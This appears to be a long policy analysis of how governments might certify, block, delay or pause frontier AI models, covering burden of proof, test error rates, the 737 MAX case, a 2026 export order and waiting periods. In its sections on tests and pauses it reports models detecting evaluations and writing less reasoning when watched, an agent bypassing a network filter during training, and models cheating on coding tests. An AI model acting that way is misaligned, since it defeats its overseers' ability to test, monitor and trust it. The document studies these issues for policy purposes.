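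The 2025 text of SB 813, a California bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Applicants had to show how they would stay independent of the AI industry, and the attorney general could withdraw the designation if they did not. Certification would have helped developers defend themselves in some lawsuits. But developers could choose among competing certifiers, and each certifier would earn more by being easier to satisfy. The attorney general's office, which has few AI specialists, would have to supervise the certifiers well enough to offset that incentive.

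AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was more modest. Auditors would have to enrol in a public register before auditing an AI system to meet a requirement of state law, and the state would provide a way to report auditor misconduct. The register wouldn't change who hires the auditor, but it would create a record that later clients or prosecutors could consult. New York had nothing similar. Both descriptions are of the 2025 texts, and California bills can change a great deal before a final vote, as SB 1047 did.

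## Who can stop a model, and on what evidence

The evaluators and auditors described so far can find a fault and sometimes publish it, but none of them can stop a model. That takes blocking authority, the legal power to prevent a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving the American government this power over releases. It compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and took the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as the kind of agency to copy. A qualified third party would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that worsens the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that presented an unacceptable risk. Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed Advanced AI Framework with the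 essay.

### From application to withdrawal

An airliner can carry passengers only after the FAA has issued a type certificate, which approves the design. Anthropic's framework covers the same stages as aircraft certification but arranges them differently. It offers powers to block a model as options that legislators can combine, so the last column gives the main ones.

| Stage | Airliner design under the FAA | Frontier model under Anthropic's framework |
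|---|---|---|
| Submission | Manufacturer applies before the design enters service | No application; developer publishes test results on release and a risk report every six months |
| Testing | Manufacturer tests, and FAA staff or authorised company employees check | Developer tests, and an independent evaluator reviews |
| Standard of proof | Manufacturer shows that the design meets published standards | An assessment finds a significant risk of catastrophe, or required work is missing or unsound |
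| Deadline | None that forces an approval | None for a particular model |
| Decision | FAA grants or refuses the certificate | Agency imposes a fine or ban, or has to ask a court for one |
| Appeal | Safety board or federal appeals court, depending on the order | Fast-tracked judicial review |
| After release | FAA can order repairs, ground the fleet or revoke the certificate | Agency can restrict a model already in use, in extreme cases |

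Under the framework, a developer can sell a model unless an official intervenes, and the official relies mainly on documents that the developer publishes at release or later. The evaluator reviews the developer's latest risk report, which comes out twice a year, so customers could use a new model for months before any outsider had finished judging it. This is closer to a power of recall than to a licence, although the comparison with aircraft suggests a licence, because an airliner cannot fly without a certificate. Legislators could forbid release until the evaluator has reported, but that would also create the queue that critics of licensing fear.

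One optional safeguard in the framework would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. The agency could act only if the developer or the evaluator reported a bad finding, or if the process was defective, for example because a report was missing or the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access. If the evaluator cleared a model that government scientists thought dangerous, the scientists could challenge only the quality of the evaluation. This rule restrains a vindictive official, but it gives the evaluator, whom the developer has hired, much of the decision. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may shop for lenient evaluators, and suggests officially rating evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assigning them at random, as in the Gujarat trial.

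The point at which a developer must submit a model matters as much as the test. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) points out that companies had not released the models behind the summer's attacks on Hugging Face and on government websites. A check before release would have come too late. The framework's risk reports cover some models that a company uses only internally, but its remedies mention only deployment, which may or may not include internal use. Amodei's November outline extended the blocking power to training and internal use. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so an official deciding whether to permit a training run would have only a forecast and earlier models' test results.

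### Who bears the cost of doubt

Tests will often leave people unsure whether a model is dangerous, so a law has to specify who bears the burden of proof. If the developer must show that the model is safe, a model in doubt stays off the market. The developer loses sales, and if the model was harmless, customers lose its benefits. If the regulator must show that the model is dangerous, the developer can release it while the doubt remains, and a dangerous model could then harm people, including some who never used it.

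Who bears the burden of proof also affects how much evidence anyone collects. A developer that must prove its model safe has a reason to run more tests, but if it can sell the model until someone proves it dangerous, it has a reason to avoid any test whose result might count against the model. The developer also knows far more about the model than the regulator does.

American bills mostly put the burden on the government. CFO Dive reports that the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department suspend or restrict a model after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) requires a catastrophic risk to be foreseeable and material, and sets the scale of harm at the same figures as SB 53. Anthropic's October draft would have set a similar standard and added a role for a judge.

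A law can shift the burden of proof without mentioning proof, by setting what happens if a regulator doesn't respond by a deadline. In the US, a company may start human trials of a new drug 30 days after applying to the Food and Drug Administration unless the agency objects, but it can't sell the drug until the agency approves it. An AI law could likewise let a small supervised trial go ahead if officials don't respond in time, but require their approval for a general release.

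A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let H be the harm from releasing a dangerous model, C the cost of blocking a safe one, and p the probability that the model in question is dangerous. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

pH > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C / (C + H).

If a dangerous model would do nine times as much harm as blocking a safe one, an official should block any model with more than a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it would do 99 times as much, the cut-off is 1 per cent. Someone who imagines an expensive cyberattack and someone who imagines human extinction will estimate this ratio very differently, so they will favour different defaults even if they agree about every test result.

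### One test, a hundred models

Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which five are dangerous. A test flags 80 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the safe ones. Blocking every flagged model stops four dangerous models and nine or ten safe ones, and one dangerous model is approved. About 30 per cent of the blocked models are dangerous, compared with 1.2 per cent of the approved ones.

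Testers can change the pass mark. The figures for the lenient and strict versions below are illustrative.

| Version of the test | Dangerous models blocked | Safe models blocked | Dangerous models released | Chance that an approved model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (catches 60%, wrongly flags 3%) | 3 | 2.9 | 2 | 2.1% |
| Original (80%, 10%) | 4 | 9.5 | 1 | 1.2% |
| Strict (95%, 30%) | 4.75 | 28.5 | 0.25 | 0.4% |

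Moving from the original test to the strict one blocks 19 more safe models and catches 0.75 more dangerous ones on average. That is about 25 more safe models blocked for each additional dangerous one caught, so the change is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model does more than 25 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. A better test could catch more dangerous models without blocking more safe ones, but developing one takes research, whereas a legislature can lower the pass mark by amendment.

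A law that requires developers to show that a model is safe has to specify how much evidence is enough. If the cut-off is a 1 per cent chance of danger, a model that passes the original test is still slightly too risky to release. A safe model passes 90 per cent of the time and a dangerous one 20 per cent of the time, so each pass multiplies the odds of safety by 4.5. The odds start at 19 to 1 and rise to 85.5 to 1 after one pass, which is about a 1.2 per cent chance of danger. A second pass raises them to about 385 to 1, which is a 0.26 per cent chance. But the second test adds this much only if it can catch what the first one missed, and a model that behaves well because it recognises an evaluation could pass both.

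Developers will also change a blocked model and submit it again. If the changes leave the danger in place and each test has an independent 20 per cent chance of missing it, a developer that submits three times has a 49 per cent chance of passing at least once. The rule should therefore require the developer to explain what caused the failure and show that it has fixed the cause, and the earlier results should stay on the model's record.

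The real error rates of tests for dangerous models are mostly unknown. To measure how often a test misses such models, researchers need a set of models they already know to be dangerous. So few frontier models are released each year that a regulator could wait a long time for enough cases. Until then, officials would be setting the pass mark partly by guesswork.

### Staff, money and the queue

Observer's *Why Clarity, Not Control, Will Define the Global Race to Govern A.I* (2026) attributes to Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, a plan for an AI body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers. Review before release would be voluntary at first and become a condition of selling a model once the process had been shown to work. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has called federal pre-release testing a "DMV for AI", after the offices where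 Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article that admires him, quotes his prediction from August that the plan would leave models waiting in a queue, cause years of delay, let industry capture the regulator, and hand victory to China.

Whether a queue forms depends largely on staffing. Four teams that each need six weeks per model can examine about 35 models a year. If developers submit 40, the backlog grows by about five a year, and after two years a new submission waits about four months for review. A fifth team would raise capacity to 43 and stop the backlog from growing. Sacks supported his forecast by citing the years that new drugs take, but companies spend most of that time on clinical trials, before they apply to the agency for permission to sell the drug. Amodei worries that drug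 regulators will fall behind once AI produces many more candidate medicines, so he can hardly dismiss the same risk for an AI regulator.

The obvious American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers, and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. Congress allotted CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 budget year, about a seventh of what METR raised in six months. In Europe, the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them worked on research, industrial policy and other parts of the AI Act.

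If testing one model for one of the four dangers took 28 person-weeks, as METR's speed assessment of Anthropic did, testing 40 models for all four would take 4,480 person-weeks, or about 100 people working for a year. At $400,000 per person, including overheads, that would cost $40 million. A government could easily afford this, though it is four times CAISI's allotment. Hiring 100 people with the right skills on government salaries would be much harder.

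### Delegated approval and the 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough staff to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to approve work on its behalf. At Boeing about 1,500 employees did this, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. Boeing paid these employees, and its managers wanted the aircraft finished.

The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new flight-control software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down in certain conditions and relied on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing increased how far the software could move the horizontal tail in one activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Key FAA staff did not understand the final version when they approved the aircraft, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about it. The FAA had also delegated more of the certification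 work to Boeing as the project went on, from 28 of 87 certification plans early in the project to 79 of 91 by late 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight, and 189 people died. Two months later FAA analysts estimated that without a fix there might be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on new software. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the European Union and many others had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

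An AI regulator could easily repeat the first mistake, since developers change their models so often. The delay after the first crash is more troubling. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would let government-approved private bodies gradually take over checking models, provided the government keeps the authority to act when they fail. The FAA had that authority, and its own analysts had given it a reason to use it. But its officials would have had to ground an aircraft they had approved less than two years before, at great expense to a leading American manufacturer. A law could reduce this reluctance by giving the power to withdraw a model to people who took no part in approving it, much as accident investigators are separate from the FAA.

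Flying had become very safe under the same agency, so the case doesn't show that approval is useless. After the crashes, Congress limited the agency's power to delegate approval of safety-critical features and required manufacturers to disclose more about them.

### The order of 12 June

The American government has already stopped two frontier models without a licensing law. Amodei's essay appeared in the week that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. That Friday, 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter". Such a letter lets the department require an export licence for a particular item without first writing a general rule.

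Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that a letter from the department required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, or giving access to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The law firm called this use of export controls unprecedented. A US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg Government, whose *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company switched off both models for every customer, including Americans, to be sure of complying.

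The government gave little explanation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the national security concerns "undefined". The Standing's *Commerce Department forces Anthropic to disable two AI models* (2026) reports that officials believed someone had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but that the letter contained no details. Anthropic responded that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts", in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

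Two weeks later the department let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). On 30 June it withdrew the controls entirely. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes a post in which Lutnick cited an official evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong people. The German broadcaster DW reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

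The order lasted 18 days and showed that officials can act very quickly. But they published no test result, standard of proof or deadline, and federal export law exempts such orders from the usual route for challenging an agency in court. Anthropic and its customers bore the whole burden of the government's doubt, and the public still can't judge whether the order prevented any harm. The order was also badly suited to some of the dangers in Amodei's essay, because export law governs who receives a technology. Anthropic's American employees could legally have kept using both models to build their successors.

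Since June 2026, the realistic alternative to licensing has included sudden orders under laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, though opponents often compare licensing with a market in which companies release what they like. Observer reports that the handling of the Anthropic models persuaded Hassabis that Washington needed a permanent body.

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, used the episode to argue for his own bill. The Hungarian news site Mandiner reports that he found it awkward for the Commerce Department to fall back on an export law. His bill would have AI companies report incidents and failures to the government, and set up a formal response procedure, with steps from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown. Because an incident starts the process, nobody has to predict the danger from a test, and the procedure could apply to unreleased models. The approach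 fails if the company doesn't notice or report the incident, or if the first incident is itself a catastrophe. Someone also needs the authority to order a shutdown when the company would prefer a slowdown.

### False assurance and arbitrary power

Westover and Sheffield, quoted in Common Dreams, warn of a false stamp of approval, or "safety-washing". In the example of 100 models, all five dangerous models reach the public without a test, and one does with it. Approval therefore makes matters worse overall only if it makes that one model more than five times as harmful as it would otherwise have been, perhaps because customers drop their own precautions. But if the test catches only 10 per cent of dangerous models, 4.5 get through on average, and an 11 per cent increase in the harm each one does would cancel the benefit.

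Their argument is therefore weakest where tests work well. Testers can check whether a model can carry out a cyberattack by giving it a copy of a real network and seeing whether it breaks in. But a pass on a test for loss of control deserves little confidence, because testers have to predict how the model would behave with opportunities it has never had, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

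Tests also achieve little if failing them has no consequence. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz observes that the major companies already test their models before release and use outside testers, and he asks Anthropic to explain what would give a legal requirement force.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the same organisation as Westover and Sheffield. He thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable given the current science, and he sees "many huge problems" with letting officials make them. He still wants the government to have the power, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work against the public interest. This is compatible with his colleagues' warning, because one can want officials to be able to refuse a model without treating their approval as proof of safety. A law could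 reflect this by requiring each approval to list the dangers nobody tested for and to end when the developer changes the model or its safeguards.

Other critics fear the officials more than the models. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that the regulator would be the plan's single point of failure. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off. That is unfair to Amodei's wider proposals. In the June essay, Amodei asks for protection against political favouritism, and the framework would require the agency to treat equally capable models alike and let developers challenge its decisions quickly in court.

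These protections do much more to restrain an official who blocks too many models than one who approves too many. Under the framework, a developer can appeal a restriction, but nobody can appeal when the agency leaves a dangerous model alone. An official could therefore help a favoured company by not acting. Legislators could let state attorneys general, or the evaluator who examined the model, challenge such a decision in court, and could require the agency to publish its reasons for not acting.

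Capture could also mean rules that keep out competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The framework covers a developer of models above 10^25 FLOP only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, so an ordinary start-up would be exempt. The accusation is stronger for a well-funded newcomer, which would become subject to the full rules just as it began to compete with Anthropic.

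Requiring the agency to win a lawsuit before it acts would protect companies best, but a dangerous model could spread before the case was decided. For imminent dangers, the framework lets the agency block a model at once, but the order lapses after a set period unless a court upholds it. Under this rule, Lutnick could have sent his letter on the same Friday in June. He would then have had to show a judge, in a closed hearing if necessary, what he knew about the jailbreak.

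## Slowing development: waiting periods and pauses

Before an official can block a model, somebody has to judge that it is dangerous. A rule that slows every frontier developer equally avoids that judgment, which makes it attractive while tests remain unreliable. Such a rule can take two quite different forms, a pause or a waiting period. Under a waiting period, a developer may finish a new frontier model but must wait a fixed time before using it to make later models more capable. Amodei proposes a waiting period and calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

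### Writing the waiting period down

Amodei's outline for a law would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before anyone could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own models. The forum post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) contains the most fully drafted version. It would bar a company from using a new model internally, except for safety testing, until a set number of days after the company files the model's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's weights. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the auditor can later confirm that the model in use is the one that went through the waiting period, without keeping a copy of it.

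| | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's trial | annawang's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days | 10 days at first, perhaps rising to 90 |
| Models covered | Those with significantly greater capabilities | Those that advance the frontier | Those substantially better than the last model to finish its wait |
| Clock starts | End of training | End of training | Auditor receives the hash |
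| Barred | Improving future frontier models | Research to make future models more capable | All internal use except safety testing |
| Exempt | Other uses | Safety and security research | Further training of the same model, and named emergencies |
| Who may extend it | A qualified agency | Anthropic | The legislature |
| Who checks | Possibly an evaluator | No outsider named | The auditor |

Training has no obvious end date. Developers save intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, and one saved a month before training ends may already be good at research. If the waiting period starts only when training ends, staff could use that checkpoint freely in the meantime. annawang's version closes this gap by applying the waiting period to every checkpoint while letting the developer continue training.

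"Significantly greater" also needs a point of comparison. Suppose a rule covers any model that scores at least 10 points higher on some scale, and a company improves its model by 4 points at a time. If officials compare each update with the one before, the rule will never cover any of them. If they compare it with the last model that completed a wait, as annawang suggests, the third update is 12 points better and has to wait. annawang would also penalise a developer that wrongly claimed its model was exempt, but does not specify the penalty.

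The trial's wording restricts only Anthropic's own use of its models. Anthropic could sell a new model during those 14 days, and a rival that bought access could in principle use it for AI research before Anthropic did. Amodei's proposed law would stop American rivals from doing this, but a foreign developer could still learn from any model sold to the public.

### Three generations on a calendar

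*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project to estimate how much waiting periods would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). In that model, a 60-day wait delays ASI by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait applies to every new generation of models. But each 60-day wait sets the company back by less than 60 days, because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

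A simplified example shows both effects. Suppose each new generation would take people 360 days of research without AI. A company has an older model that makes research 1.5 times as fast, and on day 0 it finishes Model A, which makes research twice as fast. It then builds Models B, C and D in turn. B will make research three times as fast, and C four times as fast.

| | No wait | 60-day waits, research continues | 60-day waits, research stops |
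|---|---|---|---|
| Model B finished | Day 180 | Day 195 | Day 240 |
| Model C finished | Day 300 | Day 335 | Day 420 |
| Model D finished | Day 390 | Day 440 | Day 570 |

During the first wait, the company uses the older model and gets through 60 × 1.5 = 90 days' worth of work. It does the remaining 270 with Model A, which takes 135 days, so it finishes Model B on day 195. The wait has cost 15 days. The three waits together cost 50 days, compared with 180 if all research had stopped. As long as a wait ends before the next model is finished, the delay to each generation is

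L × (1 − s_old / s_new)

where L is the length of the wait and s is the speed of research with the old or the new model. With 14-day waits, the company would finish Model D only about 12 days late.

By the same formula, a 60-day wait delays research by about five days if the new model makes research only a tenth faster than the old one does, by 30 days if it doubles the speed, and by 54 days if it makes research ten times as fast. A waiting period therefore has the largest effect when a new model would accelerate research most, which is when its supporters most want a delay. By this simple arithmetic, Gould and Bostock's results resemble the effect of four or five successive doublings of research speed, with a wait after each.

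### What drives the forecast

The AI Futures model is much more detailed than that example. It represents AI research as a loop in which AI writes more of the code and chooses better experiments, the experiments yield more efficient ways to train models, and better training and a growing supply of chips together produce more capable AI. It needs assumptions about how fast compute grows, how much of the work AI can take over, and how quickly AI acquires "research taste", the judgment to pick experiments worth running.

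Lifland published his own results from the AI Futures Project's model the day before Gould and Bostock published theirs. He found that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These figures fit Gould and Bostock's well but provide little independent confirmation, because both analyses rely on the same model and would be wrong if it misrepresents how research works.

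Lifland calls his assumptions generous. He supposed that the longer waits began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. Congress could not plausibly pass a law that soon, and Amodei would exempt models that are only slightly better than the last. The later start and the exemption would both reduce the delay. Lifland also stresses that his figures are medians of very wide distributions.

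The assumption about AI's research taste may matter more than the length of the wait. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the AI Futures model with help from Anthropic's Fable 5.2. In the original model, AI's research taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. An average human researcher who improved that much would be in the top 0.2 per cent. The variant divides taste into two skills. One is picking small experiments whose gains will hold at full scale, which AI can practise because results come quickly. The other is knowing whether a better test score reflects real value, which is much harder to check.

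When ronbodkin slowed the second skill's growth to half a standard deviation a year, the forecast date for an AI that outdoes top experts moved from June 2027 to February 2029. That 20-month shift is nearly five times the delay from a 60-day wait. Nobody has measured which rate is right. If the slower one is closer, new models will speed up research less, and each wait will probably gain less time, but there will also be more time even without a wait.

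### The case for a short wait, and the case against

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction from running away. The comparison fits better than the modest delays suggest, because the forecasts describe the most likely course of events, while a control rod exists for the unlikely case in which the reaction accelerates sharply. If each model helps to build the next, a 60-day wait limits the sequence to at most about six models a year, however fast training becomes. A 90-day wait allows four, and a 14-day wait allows 26, which is a very weak limit on speed.

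The other benefit is time for people to study a new model before it changes anything else. Fourteen days is not much for outside assessors. METR's study of Anthropic's speed took 11 weeks, and even the two-person pilot at OpenAI took three weeks. annawang expects the problem to grow, because faults that appear only when many copies of a model work together, or when one works for a long time, take longer to find. A fixed waiting period can also end before the testers have finished, so Amodei's provision for an agency to extend the wait matters at least as much as the initial 60 to 90 days.

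Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14-day wait. He supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before people lose the ability to stop AI, and that no progress takes place during the waits. Anthropic's offer would then gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. He intended this as a generous estimate, and Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days suggests that it was. He objects mainly on moral grounds, because Amodei favours longer waits but won't adopt them until competitors have to do the same. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its rivals do. Someone who puts the danger much lower, or who believes a less careful company would take Anthropic's place, won't accept that conclusion.

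The AI Futures Project views waiting periods more favorably. Lifland finds them promising, thinks the 14-day trial is useful practice, and wants longer ones. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei wrote in September about the benefits of "even an extra year or two", and that 60 days would gain only about a third of a year. The project has floated a rule under which companies could do AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier. In the example above, a nine-month wait would delay Model D by 185 days, compared with 50 for a 60-day wait. The delay would grow by a smaller proportion than the wait because the company would finish each new model before the previous one had completed its wait.

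### Who would know?

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article by a software engineer, argues that Anthropic's trial has a more basic weakness. Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could judge what counts as capability research, but it doesn't say that anyone will check that Anthropic keeps to the 14 days, record which tasks used the new model, or publish the record. The engineer compares the promise to a written instruction that a coding agent may ignore, and prefers a control built into the software.

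Such a control is feasible because a model of this kind runs on its developer's computers, where the developer can log every request. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. If a new model ran only there until its wait ended, few employees could misuse it and an evaluator would have one set of logs to sample. METR's six embedded staff could probably sample those logs now, since their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Tech Trenches is right that no one has announced a check, but too pessimistic if it means that no outsider could ever perform one.

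Even with complete logs, people could dispute whether a model was used for safety research or to advance AI capabilities. According to Mynavi News, Anthropic will still use a model for security and safety research during its waiting period, once it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. But safety research overlaps with research that makes models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings teach a model to behave as they want, began largely as safety research, and it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. An engineer who uses a new model to find out why an older one cheats on programming tests may end up with a model that is both more honest and better at programming.

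A rule could handle the overlap in two ways. annawang's version bars everything except safety testing, so an auditor can treat any other request in the logs as a violation. But it also stops the developer from using its best model to repair its own security. Amodei's version allows such repairs but requires somebody to classify thousands of ambiguous tasks. A compromise would allow safety research during the wait only in projects that an evaluator had approved beforehand, and would keep the results from the teams that train new models until the wait ended.

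### What stops during a pause, and what goes on

A pause needs even more drafting than a waiting period, because AI development includes many activities that can stop separately. A company could stop pretraining its next model but continue reinforcement learning on its present one, or stop all training and continue to sell its existing models. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* points out that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and everyone could go on using today's chatbots. Each of the 2026 pauses covered only some of these activities, and the company concerned set the terms.

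| Pause | What stopped | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Tighter security and more safety tests |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards |
| Anthropic, November to January 2027 | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its safety and security |
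| Anthropic, autumn | General release of some newer models | Better filters against misuse |

OpenAI's August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and the discovery that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. 80,000 Hours calls the pause expensive and admirable, but reports that Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told the model that someone was reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works, it wrote much less. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The company had allowed time for tests without committing to what it would do if they were inconclusive, and a pause that only has to last until "after testing" can end whatever the tests show.

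The September pause was broader. OpenAI had found on 20 September that an agent had bypassed a network filter during a training run and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that this triggered the pause, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, but nobody outside the company had a say in whether that confidence was justified.

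Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January to better protect its model weights and improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no incident prompted the delay and that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow. Smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei acknowledged would recover some of the lost time, but by no means all of it.

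Lifland's modelling suggests that a company would recover nearly all the time lost to the six-week delay. He estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Part of the reason is that the company's compute keeps growing during the delay. If it grows by 180 per cent a year, the rate in ronbodkin's model, the company has about 13 per cent more after six weeks. It can then complete a training run planned for 100 days in about 89, which recovers about 11 of the 42 days. Six more weeks of research on how to train the model would recover more.

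Amodei nevertheless called the six weeks "substantial". In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he explains that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland are measuring different things, since a company can give up a valuable part of its commercial lead while the industry reaches dangerous capabilities almost as soon as before. The delay may still have reduced the risk, because the engineers who moved to security fixed faults.

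Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic about the dates, as Tech Trenches observes, because they saw neither the original schedule nor proof that it changed. The best evidence is the share prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay, which said that the company had chosen to delay a pretraining run "for more than a month". Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble. The prospectus presented the delay as a risk to investors, and the essay as responsible leadership. Both descriptions may be fair, but outsiders can't use either to check whether the January condition has been met.

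### Ending a pause

A fixed end date for a pause is the easiest to verify, but the pause would then end whether or not the danger had passed. Tying the end to a condition avoids this only if the condition is precise. According to thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better place. Christiano thinks that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, which explains the urgency. Turning his condition into a rule would require alignment tests that experts trust, which they don't yet have. Without them, officials could extend the pause indefinitely, or end it whenever industry complained loudly enough.

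Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei never explains how the company would find this out. A developer could make such a promise credible by naming in advance the results that would make it stop and letting an embedded evaluator announce when they had occurred. Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. Amodei's stated fear of authoritarian states is a reason not to pause alone, but his other two reasons against pausing would apply even if everyone paused.

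A slowdown can also be conditional. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose first defining the point at which automated AI research becomes seriously dangerous. If a company passed that point, the government would use incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research towards making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. This plan has little downside if the danger never arrives. But it requires officials to measure automation inside companies, which METR struggled to do even with months of access. Fist and colleagues are also unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

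### Accumulated chips and ideas

The most common objection to pauses is that they create an overhang, a stock of unused chips, data and ideas that developers will exploit all at once when the pause ends. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* attributes the present boom to one. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, factories already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and vast amounts of text were already digital. Once developers had a use for them, growth was extremely fast, and the world's AI computing capacity has increased a thousandfold since the start of 2022.

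Suppose a government stops large training runs for a year but leaves chip factories and small experiments alone. If developers' compute grew by 180 per cent that year, they would end it with 2.8 times as much. If training methods also became three times as efficient, as Epoch AI's estimate implies, the first run after the pause could have 8.4 times (2.8 × 3) the effective compute of the last one before it.

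The overhang objection is weaker than its supporters often claim. An overhang can make a one-year pause gain much less than a year, but it does not by itself bring dangerous models forward, because the chips and ideas would have accumulated without the pause too, and developers would have been using them all year. The real drawback is that capabilities arrive in one jump, so society loses the chance to learn from the weaker models in between. A pause would also slow some of the accumulation, since investors will buy fewer chips if nobody may train large models on them, and researchers need occasional large runs to learn which small-scale discoveries work at full size.

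A rule can reduce the jump by ending gradually. Officials could allow training runs to grow by a factor of 1.7 each quarter, which would spread the 8.4-fold increase over a year. They could also limit the chips themselves, but that would do much more harm to everyone who uses them for something else. A waiting period creates less of an overhang because training never stops. annawang chose not to forbid training during the wait partly for that reason, and partly because a ban would lead developers to save fewer checkpoints for testers to examine.

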